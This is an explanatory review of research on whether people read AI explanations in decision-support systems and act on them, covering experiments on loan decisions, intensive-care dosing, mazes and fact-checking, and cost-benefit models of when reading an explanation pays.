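# When people read and act on AI explanations: the role of emotion, motivation, time and stakes

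## What counts as reading an AI explanation and acting on it?

An AI explanation is information that accompanies an AI system's output and concerns why the system produced it. Banks, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices use AI in decision support systems, in which the software recommends and a person makes the final decision. In principle, a person who can see the reasons for a recommendation should notice when the reasons are bad and overrule it. Human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI system and can correct or override it, relies on people being able to do this. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and medicine have studied whether people actually do, and their answers depend largely on what they count as reading an explanation.

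Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application from a woman with $4,000 in her account. The bank's software marks the application "high risk" and lists its reasons: a low account balance, a short credit history and two recent credit enquiries. But the balance is out of date. The applicant moved $12,000 of savings into the account last week, and the new statement is in the file. An officer who compares the reasons with the file will catch the error, while one who takes in only the words "high risk" will probably refuse the loan.

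The list on the officer's screen is a feature importance explanation, which shows how much each input, or feature, raised or lowered this prediction. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have lent to the same person on £45,000. A written rationale gives the reasons in a few sentences. Cited evidence directs the reader to the material behind the recommendation, which in the officer's case is the bank statement. Some experiments also use explanations by example, which show similar past cases, or explanations by rule.

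### Four stages of engagement

Engagement with an explanation has four stages: seeking it out, looking at it, understanding it, and using it in a decision. Studies often measure one stage and draw conclusions about another.

**Seeking.** Many systems offer on-demand explanations, which appear only if the user asks for them. The officer may never ask, because "high risk" looks plausible and the queue is long, even though she might have quickly understood the reasons and acted on them. Researchers usually measure this stage by logging clicks. They can also measure willingness to pay, which is how much of a payment a participant will give up to see the explanation. Neither measure shows what the user does after opening the explanation. An officer may click because bank policy requires it, or pay because she wants something to show her manager.

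Clicks are also hard to compare between groups. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 people with clinical training judged chest X-rays with AI advice. Half could open an "evidence card" that named the region of the image to check. The researchers logged a checking action whenever a participant opened the card or inspected the image more closely. Because only one group had a card to open, the researchers treated comparisons on this measure as exploratory.

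**Looking.** The panel can be open while the officer looks only at the red label and the two buttons beneath it. Researchers measure looking by dwell time (how long a person spends on a screen or part of it) or by eye tracking, which records fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot). A simpler check is to hide an instruction inside the explanation and see who follows it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, and most of their participants missed the instruction.

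Long dwell time may reflect care, confusion or simply the amount of text. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, point out that a text-heavy explanation takes more looking to get through than a chart. People can also fail to notice something that is in view. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, inserted a picture of a gorilla into a fingerprint-matching task, and professional analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. They interpret this as a by-product of skill at filtering out irrelevant detail. An officer who has processed thousands of files may likewise filter out a stale balance.

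Another difficulty is deciding where people should look. The officer catches the error only if she looks at the bank statement as well as the explanation. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the median share of viewing time on the advice area from 18.8% to 23.7%, while participants looked less at the shift plan itself. The paper interprets this as a sign that the explanations reduced the need for manual checking, but the same gaze data could also mean that participants stopped checking when they should not have.

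Han and colleagues designed an evidence card to prompt people to look at the X-ray again. When the AI was wrong, participants with access to the card moved their eyes between the advice and the image about 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 without it, and looked at the image for 5.1 seconds rather than 4.3. The share of decision time they spent on the image did not change significantly. The researchers caution that frequent gaze shifts can come from uncertainty or a hard case as well as from checking.

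**Understanding.** An officer can read every word of an explanation and still misunderstand it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant much like hers, whose explanation suggests that he raise his balance from $4,000 to $14,000 and reapply. Most readers would infer that $16,000 is also enough, or that a similar applicant with a slightly different income could follow the same advice. Both inferences can be wrong when the model is complex.

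For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information that an explanation did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without realising it. Some treated the shape of a curve, which showed how the prediction would change as one feature varied, as proof of how important that feature was. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. The interviews show how someone could pass a recall test and still draw a false conclusion, though nine are too few to show how common the problem is.

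Recall and comprehension questions, the usual measure of reading, have a second weakness because they make people pay attention. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two tasks built on the same 24 photographs of meals. In one, participants had to predict the AI's answer about fat content from its explanation, which nobody can do properly while ignoring the explanation. In the other, they made their own judgement with the AI's help and could attend to its reasons as much or as little as they liked. People preferred one style of explanation in the first task and a different style in the second. When 11 people did the judgement task while thinking aloud, their preferences resembled those from the prediction task, probably because talking made them think harder. A comprehension test therefore measures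 what people can understand when they are made to try, and is weaker evidence of what an officer takes in during ordinary work.

**Using.** The officer may understand perfectly well that the balance is stale and refuse the loan anyway, because an override means writing a memo. The common measure of use is switching: changing one's first decision to match the AI's advice. Where the decision is a number, Nagendran and colleagues use a graded version:

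influence = (final decision − first decision) / (AI advice − first decision)

If the officer first sets a credit limit of $10,000, the AI recommends $20,000, and she settles on $15,000, the influence is 0.5. An influence of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full.

Both measures pick up the effect of the advice itself, even when the reasons contributed nothing. An officer who leans towards approval may see "high risk" and change her mind without reading any of the reasons. To isolate the effect of the reasons, a study needs a comparison group that gets only the advice. Even then, a difference between the groups doesn't show that the content of the reasons persuaded people, because they may take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of good advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which both good and poor explanations increased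 the influence of advice.

A measure based on switching also misses the case that matters most for oversight. Suppose the officer leans towards approval, reads the reasons, finds the stale balance and approves the loan. Because she has not switched, she appears the same in the data as a colleague who approved it without looking at the screen.

### Following the advice when it is right, and when it is wrong

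Whether people should follow AI advice depends on whether the advice is correct. Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

In the loan case, refusing the applicant because of the old balance is overreliance. But the table leaves out what the officer would have done without the AI. If she already meant to refuse, the wrong advice changed nothing, yet a simple count would still record overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used a pair of measures designed to avoid this problem. Relative AI reliance measures whether people who start with a wrong answer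 switch to the AI's correct one. Relative self-reliance measures whether people who start with the right answer keep it when the AI is wrong.

Both require a record of the first decision, so it matters when the person sees the AI's advice. In a one-step workflow, the person sees the case and the advice together and decides once. In a two-step workflow, the person records a decision, sees the advice, then decides again. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used a two-step workflow for loans, in which participants first judged each applicant's creditworthiness from eleven features without help. This workflow has become nearly standard in experiments on reliance, and 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used two or more steps.

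Asking people to choose before they see the AI's advice provides this extra information, but it also changes the behaviour under study. Buçinca and colleagues class it as cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before accepting advice. Many officers using a one-step system would never have formed a firm view, and Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no obvious way to find out whether a person had a first choice without forcing one. Two-step experiments may therefore overstate how well people do with a system that shows its recommendation immediately.

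### Why satisfaction ratings are poor evidence

Researchers have often asked people whether an explanation helped, which is much easier than checking whether they read it and acted on it. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that a considerable part of the literature assessed satisfaction through questionnaires and interviews. But people can be satisfied with explanations that don't help them.

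*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with 189 people who were learning to choose the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. One group practised without explanations. Another got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 pays the most in the long run. The third got real reasons, such as that a person with a long life ahead should wait for larger monthly payments. On a later test without help, participants who had seen real reasons missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had seen empty explanations. These two groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. The evidence that real reasons helped more than no explanation was weaker, because the difference was statistically significant for the bonus money participants earned but not for the size of their errors. The task also involved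 learning a rule rather than catching bad advice.

In the meal experiment, when participants made their own judgements, 63% preferred the AI that listed the ingredients it had recognised to the AI that showed similar meals. Yet when the AI's recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. Choosing between the two by survey would therefore have let more of the AI's errors through. Ratings do not seem to reflect how often people look at an explanation either. Among the 19 intensive-care doctors whom Nagendran and colleagues studied, there was no correlation between how useful a doctor said an explanation was and how often the doctor looked at it, although a modest correlation could have gone undetected with so few doctors.

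Self-reports can also understate how much an explanation helps. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people loan applications to approve or reject, with several styles of explanation. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable, but these explanations improved their overall accuracy.

### Affect and motivation

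Affect, psychologists' general word for feeling, may partly explain why the same officer would check the reasons in the morning and skip them at four o'clock. Psychologists commonly describe affect on two scales. Arousal is how activated a person is, from drowsy to agitated, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, boredom is unpleasant and low, and contentment is pleasant and low. It helps to keep the scales separate because a calm officer and a bored one have similar arousal but may treat a panel of reasons quite differently.

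Motivation is what makes a person spend effort on one thing rather than another. For the officer, it includes her bonus, the blame she would get for a default, her wish to treat the applicant fairly, and perhaps a wish not to learn something that would make it awkward to refuse him. Buçinca and colleagues hold that people are reluctant to think hard unless something motivates or forces them to, though some enjoy it more than others. Psychologists measure this disposition as need for cognition.

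Emotion and motivation may affect the four stages differently. A worried officer may open the panel at once but take in very little of it. Researchers would then find that worry increases engagement if they logged her clicks, but reduces it if they tested her comprehension.

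## How often do people read explanations, and does reading change their decisions?

People often spend only a few seconds on an AI explanation, especially when the AI agrees with them. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an experiment by Spillner and colleagues at the University of Bremen, which was designed to test how an explanation's format affects trust in the AI. The researchers assumed that participants would read every explanation carefully. When they found that many had not, they went back through the data to see what participants had paid attention to and what had changed their minds.

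### The student drop-out experiment

The researchers recruited people online and analysed answers from 283 of them. Each participant looked at the records of 15 university students in Portugal, including their grades, family background and debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. The stated aim was to direct extra help to those likely to drop out. The experiment used a two-step workflow. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%).

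Seventy-two people saw only the suggestion. The others also saw a feature importance explanation, shown as coloured highlighting in the student's record (74 people), a bar chart (63) or written text (74).

In the text and bar-chart groups, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% did not follow it. This was a poor test of how many people read explanations. The instruction appeared only in the easiest of the 15 cases, where every participant had already picked the correct answer and the AI agreed. Anyone who read the instruction but took it for a mistake would also have failed the test. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well, and they conclude only that most participants did not read every explanation in detail.

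The timings are more informative because they cover all the cases. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The median time for the second decision was 5.9 seconds, although a few people took several minutes. The second decision took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with the suggestion alone, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. Participants must have looked at some of what was on the screen, but the longer times may only reflect how much there was to read.

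When the AI agreed with a participant's first choice, the second decision took only 54% as long as when it disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people lose interest in the reasons once the AI has confirmed their view. This is plausible, but the researchers found no sign that the 54% ratio differed between the groups, and one group had no explanation to read. Some of the time difference must come from the decision itself, since keeping an answer takes less thought than reconsidering it.

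Participants were right 75.1% of the time when they made the second decision in under two seconds, compared with 66.8% when they took more than 20 seconds. This is probably because harder decisions took longer.

### What changed people's minds

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, about the same as the 73% they would have scored by copying every suggestion without looking at the student's record.

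Text and bar-chart explanations made people more likely to switch, while highlighting had no significant effect. Spillner and colleagues write that participants with a text explanation were 6.5 times as likely to switch as those with none, but 6.5 is an odds ratio. If 40 in 100 people would switch without an explanation, an odds ratio of 6.5 means that about 81 in 100 would switch with one, which is roughly twice as many. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 21.7. The text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round of the study, which used a different AI model for the advice, so the format may not account for all of the difference.

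The text explanations had their greatest effect on people with no previous experience of AI. When the AI disagreed with them, these participants switched almost as often if it was wrong (73.3%) as if it was right (76.7%). Among people with AI experience, the figures were 36.9% and 51.1%. But experienced participants who saw a bar chart followed the AI slightly more often when it was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). These percentages come from small subgroups, and the researchers did not test the differences between them. The whole analysis was also exploratory. The researchers decided what to look for after seeing the results, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a pattern.

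In the two-step workflow, the longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to give it up. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people become attached to an answer they have worked for. If so, asking people to decide first could help them resist bad advice but also make them more stubborn about their own mistakes.

### Doctors and ward managers

Online participants lose nothing if they misjudge a stranger's chance of graduating. Professionals making decisions in their own field might read explanations more carefully, and two eye-tracking experiments in hospitals provide some evidence on whether they do.

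In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, looked at the AI's recommended doses on a large screen, then confirmed or changed the prescription. Four explanations appeared on the screen with the recommendation. For two of the six patients, the researchers had made the recommended doses dangerously high or low.

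The 2024 paper by Nagendran and colleagues analyses the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked properly. Both papers describe the same experiment, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe dose recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically, compared with 29% of the safe ones. If requests for a senior opinion also count as rejections, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92%. The doctors' eyes also came to rest on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. But the extra attention went mostly to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. The doctors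 also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient any more when the advice was unsafe.

The doctors probably recognised a dangerous dose as soon as they saw it, because it was far from the dose they had just chosen themselves. An experienced doctor doesn't need to know which features counted most towards the AI's recommendation to notice such an error. The explanations could not have helped much either, because the researchers showed the same ones with the safe and unsafe versions of each patient's recommendation. A subtler error might have led the doctors to read the explanations, or they might have missed it. We can't tell which from this experiment, because the researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme.

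The doctors' blinking is a further hint that they did not study the AI screen closely. People tend to blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output, compared with 12 times a minute while looking at the chart, monitor and patient.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* describes the second hospital experiment, which involved 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers. The AI proposed changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and one version of the software showed a short reason beneath each proposal, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The reasons drew participants' eyes away from the plan, whose median share of viewing time fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

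This shift in attention had no visible effect on what participants did. They accepted an average of 4.50 of the six proposals with explanations and 4.44 without, and were equally confident in both versions. Yet most of those who engaged with the explanations called them useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Three participants never noticed the explanations, even though they were wearing eye-tracking glasses and knew the researchers were watching. The researchers counted acceptances but didn't score the quality of the proposals, so participants could have accepted better or worse proposals with the explanations without changing the total.

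None of these studies found that people who look longer are more likely to follow the advice. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong correlation between how often doctors looked and how much the AI influenced their doses. In the drop-out experiment, people who took longer over the second decision were not reliably more likely to switch, once the analysis controlled for the explanation's format. Reading may still help. Careful readers should follow good advice more and bad advice less, and these effects could cancel out in an analysis that combines both kinds of advice, as Spillner and colleagues' did.

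Looking at explanations seems to help people understand a system. Wang (2026), in *Is explanation the cure?*, tracked people's eyes as they read explanations of film recommendations. Those who spent longer looking at the explanations understood the system better, but did not trust it more or think better of it.

### When people can check the evidence

The most encouraging results on reading come from fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online participants eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to read two documents the AI had used, in the same window. They then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

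Almost two-thirds of participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies, people clicked on the links that an AI gave to its sources only 10–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues think that placing the documents beside the verdict saved people effort. It probably also helped that there were only two documents to open, and that the AI was wrong about half of the claims and often reported low certainty, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. People who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

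Two of the three groups also saw a written rationale, which explained either the verdict or the AI's level of certainty. The rationales made people less likely to consult the documents. In the group without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% and 55% in the groups with one. Participants seem to have used the rationale as a summary instead of reading the originals. Reading less did no measurable harm, since all three groups followed the AI about equally often, whether it was right or wrong. But the documents were short and the rationales quoted from them, so a loan officer who relied on a summary of a long file would be taking a greater risk.

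People may open a document without reading it. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents improved people's decisions.

In a car-pricing task, explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at catching its errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI was multimodal, using both photographs and technical specifications, and was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only its verdict, while others also saw a written explanation. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

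Participants were about three percentage points more accurate overall when they had explanations. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading this as better judgement. The AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who agreed with it more often would score better, even if they agreed at random. Someone who followed every verdict would have beaten the most successful group, which scored 66.9%. If the AI were less reliable than the participants, the same increase in agreement would lower their accuracy.

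The table below shows how often participants in the three online experiments followed right and wrong advice. A large gap between the last two columns means that participants could tell right advice from wrong.

| Experiment | What participants saw with the advice | Followed when AI was right | Followed when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues, no AI experience | Text explanation | 76.7% | 73.3% |
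| Spillner and colleagues, AI experience | Text explanation | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents and reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Written explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% |

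The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and the figures from Spillner and colleagues cover only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant. Still, the gap is widest in the fact-checking experiment, where people could compare the verdict with its source. In the car experiment, the explanations described how the AI reached its verdict but added no new evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues think this is why the explanations did so little to expose errors. The table is consistent with their suggestion, but a proper test would have to vary the evidence within a single task.

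### Explanations that persuade by their presence

If people follow advice more when it comes with reasons, but no more selectively, they may be responding to the presence of reasons rather than their content. Researchers call an explanation placebic if it contains no information but still affects people as a real one would. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which placebic explanations increased trust. In the nurse-scheduling study, the researchers suspect that the short reasons similarly reassured participants who did not weigh them up.

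Warren and colleagues' experiment included something close to a placebo, though not by design. The group without a written rationale instead saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage. This group rated the usefulness of the "explanation" at 4.7 on average on a seven-point scale, not far below the 5.1 from participants who saw real reasons for the verdict. They said they had used it in about a third of their decisions, and they followed the AI about as often as the participants who saw real reasons.

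Spillner and colleagues remark that when a language model cites a source, people, themselves included, often notice that the source is there without paying much attention to what it says. A loan officer could do the same with a list of three reasons, taking its length and tidy layout as a sign that the software had worked properly.

Other evidence suggests that some people do take in the content of explanations. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who had practised with real reasons did better on a later test than people who had practised with empty ones, so some of them must have absorbed the reasons. Several of the fact-checkers also described finding flaws in the AI's reasoning by reading its rationale. People may take in the content when they are trying to learn something or suspect a mistake, and otherwise settle for there being an explanation. To measure how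 much of the effect comes from the mere presence of an explanation, researchers would need to compare real reasons, empty reasons and no reasons, with both right and wrong advice. None of the experiments in the table made that comparison.

### What surprise does to attention

People slow down when they disagree with the AI and speed up when they agree with it. In the drop-out experiment, participants abandoned only 0.68% of the answers that the AI had confirmed.

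This is often a sensible way to save effort. Participants in that experiment were right 65.5% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right in about 48% of cases and both wrong in about 9%. An answer they agreed on would then be correct roughly 84% of the time, more often than either alone. The real figure is probably lower, because a misleading case can lead both to the wrong answer.

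But people who check less carefully when the AI agrees with them will miss the errors they share with it. Suppose the loan officer already doubts the applicant because her credit history is short. The label "high risk" confirms the doubt, so the officer doesn't read the explanation and never finds out that the software used an old balance. An explanation might also reveal that the software had counted an applicant's neighbourhood against him, but an officer with the same prejudice has little reason to read it.

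When the AI surprises people, it is less clear where their extra attention goes. In intensive care, it went mainly to the recommended dose. People may need direction before they check anything else, which Han and colleagues tried to provide with an evidence card that showed readers where to look on an X-ray.

Conflict within the AI's assessment appears to have much less effect than conflict with the user's opinion. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants two AI verdicts on each car, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. When the verdicts conflicted, people who saw them rejected wrong advice about as often as people who saw only the overall verdict (46.7% of the time compared with 46.2%). When the verdicts matched, people who saw them rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% compared with 37.5%). The match should not have reassured them, because the researchers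 had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not its verdicts matched. The researchers did not record where participants looked, so some may never have noticed a conflict.

Surprise also requires a prior opinion that the AI contradicts. An officer who sees "high risk" before opening the file may not have one. Spillner and colleagues expect that people often form a quick impression anyway and would read more when the advice contradicts it. They could not test this because their analysis covered only participants who recorded a choice before seeing the AI's.

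## When do people think an explanation is worth the effort?

Reading an explanation takes time, and because the AI's advice is usually right, most of that time brings no benefit. People who skip explanations may therefore be making a fairly sensible choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a cost-benefit account and tests it in five experiments.

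Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh, often unconsciously, the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they would gain by getting the answer right. Other researchers had attributed overreliance to mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. Accepting the advice takes no effort but sometimes leads to a wrong answer. People can check it by doing the whole task themselves or by following the explanation. Under this proposal, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

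The researchers think this is why so many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't help. In one, people judged the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. Estimating the calories in each ingredient and adding them up is about as much work as guessing the total, so participants had little reason to use the list.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people recruited online to find the way out of mazes. They varied the effort involved by changing the size of the maze, which made it easy, medium or hard. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. The AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the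 AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Maze size, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced it in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340, half of them from the first experiment | Higher with written directions, in both medium and hard mazes |
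| How obvious the explanation made the AI's mistakes | 286, all but 31 from the first two experiments | Lower when mistakes were more obvious |
| Pay for each correct answer (1 cent or 50 cents) | 114 | Lower with 50 cents |
| Maze size and type of explanation, to see how much pay people would give up for an explanation | 76 | Not measured |

The written directions listed every step ("left, up, right"), and participants had to match these steps to the maze themselves. People who saw the directions accepted about as many wrong exits as people who saw no explanation. The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, so the difference in results between the two must come from how hard the directions were to use.

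In the third experiment, the most obvious explanation turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong exit. But only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each. The blue line also showed them where the error was, which left them little to check. A real system that could find the error in its own reasoning could correct the answer instead.

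The highlighted path seems to have made more difference than the fifty-fold increase in the bonus, with estimated effects of 2.47 and 0.93 on a statistical scale that does not convert directly into percentages. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed. The result also cannot show that the larger bonus made people study the explanation, because half of the participants had no explanation, and those who did could have avoided the AI's mistakes by solving the maze themselves.

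The fifth experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller payment for solving it with an explanation as well. The software adjusted the smaller payment after each choice until the two options seemed about equally good. Someone who found 60 credits with the explanation as good as 100 without it valued the explanation at 40 credits. On average, people valued the highlighted path about 19 credits more than the written directions, or roughly 2 cents per maze. They also valued explanations about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones.

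These results support the cost-benefit account, but the account is hard to disprove. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted that the highlighted path would reduce overreliance in medium mazes, and when it didn't, they suggested that the mazes had not been hard enough. They had also stopped two earlier experiments, which used questions about Wikipedia passages, because no large effect appeared. They concluded that the hard version of that task was also too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed the text for keywords. If researchers can judge a task's difficulty only by whether explanations helped, the account will fit any result. The fifth experiment partly addresses this problem because it measured the value of explanations separately.

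A maze is also an unusually favourable case, because a person who traces the suggested path knows for certain whether the AI is right. Most AI explanations don't allow that kind of check. The loan officer who reads "short credit history" learns what the software counted against the applicant, but not whether the applicant will repay. She can catch the out-of-date balance only because the new statement is in the file. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were more informative than usual. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do.

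### When does reading pay?

A simple inequality illustrates the trade-off. It is a simplification for this purpose and does not come from Vasconcelos and colleagues. Reading an explanation pays if

e × d × V > c

where e is the chance, as the person sees it, that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that reading will reveal the error, V is the value to the person of catching it, and c is the cost of reading.

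Suppose someone who reviews cases online thinks the AI is wrong one time in ten (e = 0.1). Reading the explanation would reveal half of the errors (d = 0.5), and she earns an extra 20 cents for each one she catches (V = $0.20). Reading an explanation then earns her an average of 1 cent (0.1 × 0.5 × $0.20). If it takes 30 seconds and her time is worth $12 an hour, the rate in most of the maze experiments, reading costs her 10 cents, so she would do better to skip it. Reading would break even only if catching an error were worth $2.

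The table shows how the break-even value changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | e | d | Reading time | Break-even V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.1 | 0.5 | 30 seconds | $2.00 |
| The AI disagrees with her, so she suspects an error | 0.4 | 0.5 | 30 seconds | $0.50 |
| The explanation is hard to check | 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 seconds | $10.00 |
| The explanation makes errors obvious | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 seconds | $0.19 |

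Disagreement raises e, which makes reading more worthwhile and may be one reason people take longer to decide when the AI contradicts them. An explanation that is hard to check lowers d and may also raise c. In the last row, reading is just about worthwhile at her original pay of 20 cents.

Higher pay raises V. Suppose a participant in the maze experiment expected the AI to be wrong one time in five and would always spot the error by tracing the path. The 1-cent bonus would then justify 0.6 seconds of checking, and the 50-cent bonus 30 seconds.

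Whether people think an explanation is worth reading depends on its value to them, which may be very different from its value to everyone else. If the loan officer refuses an applicant who would have repaid, the applicant may lose thousands of dollars and the bank loses the interest. The officer probably loses nothing, because nobody will find out that the loan would have been repaid. But if she approves a loan and the borrower defaults, her manager will know. She therefore has more reason to read the explanation when the software recommends approval than when it recommends refusal, even if both mistakes do equal harm.

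The inequality leaves out the possibility of ignoring the explanation and working through the case alone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model this choice. In their model, a person accepts the AI's advice whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

where P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, P(H) is the chance that the person would be right alone, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer, and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

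Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong answer earns nothing, and working alone takes effort worth 1 penny. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone should still accept advice from an AI that is right only 75% of the time. Following the AI earns her 4.5 pence on average, while working alone earns 5.4 pence less a penny of effort, or 4.4 pence. She already knows exactly how accurate both are, so telling her more about the AI's accuracy would not help. For working alone to be worth the effort, she would need a larger reward or an easier way of checking.

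### Motives other than reward

In the first three maze experiments, participants earned the same amount whether their answers were right or wrong, so V was zero in monetary terms and they had no financial reason to check anything. The clearer explanations still reduced overreliance, so people must have cared about something other than money. A few participants said they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to be right.

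In 2020, the psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out a broader account of why people seek information, based on three motives. The instrumental motive is the wish to act better, as when the officer reads the reasons to make the right decision. The hedonic motive is the wish to feel better, or to avoid feeling worse. An applicant might gladly open the explanation for an approval but leave the one for a refusal unread. The cognitive motive is the wish to understand. It could lead a curious officer to look up how the software treats short credit histories even when she has no doubt about her current case.

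*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies these motives to AI explanations. It is a position paper with no data, so its examples show what the theory would predict, not what people have done. In one example, a person using an AI assistant for financial planning skips the parts labelled "limitations" and "assumptions" because reading them would cause anxiety. In another, a person keeps asking an AI why it forecasts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the forecast will help them change the outcome. Because the outcome depends on things outside the person's control, reading the explanations doesn't improve any decision.

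The inequality can't account for the first example. It treats an explanation as worth nothing at worst, so that the only reason to skip one is to save time. In Sharot and Sunstein's account, information can have negative value, and people may avoid it even when it is free and takes no time to read. One way to include this is to add two terms to the left-hand side:

e × d × V + h + k > c

Here h is how much better or worse the person expects to feel after reading, and k is the value of understanding more. Either can be negative. In the starting example, the reviewer gains 1 cent from reading and loses 10 cents' worth of time, so she would read if her curiosity were worth more than 9 cents. If she expected to find that she had made an embarrassing mistake, even a large bonus might not get her to read.

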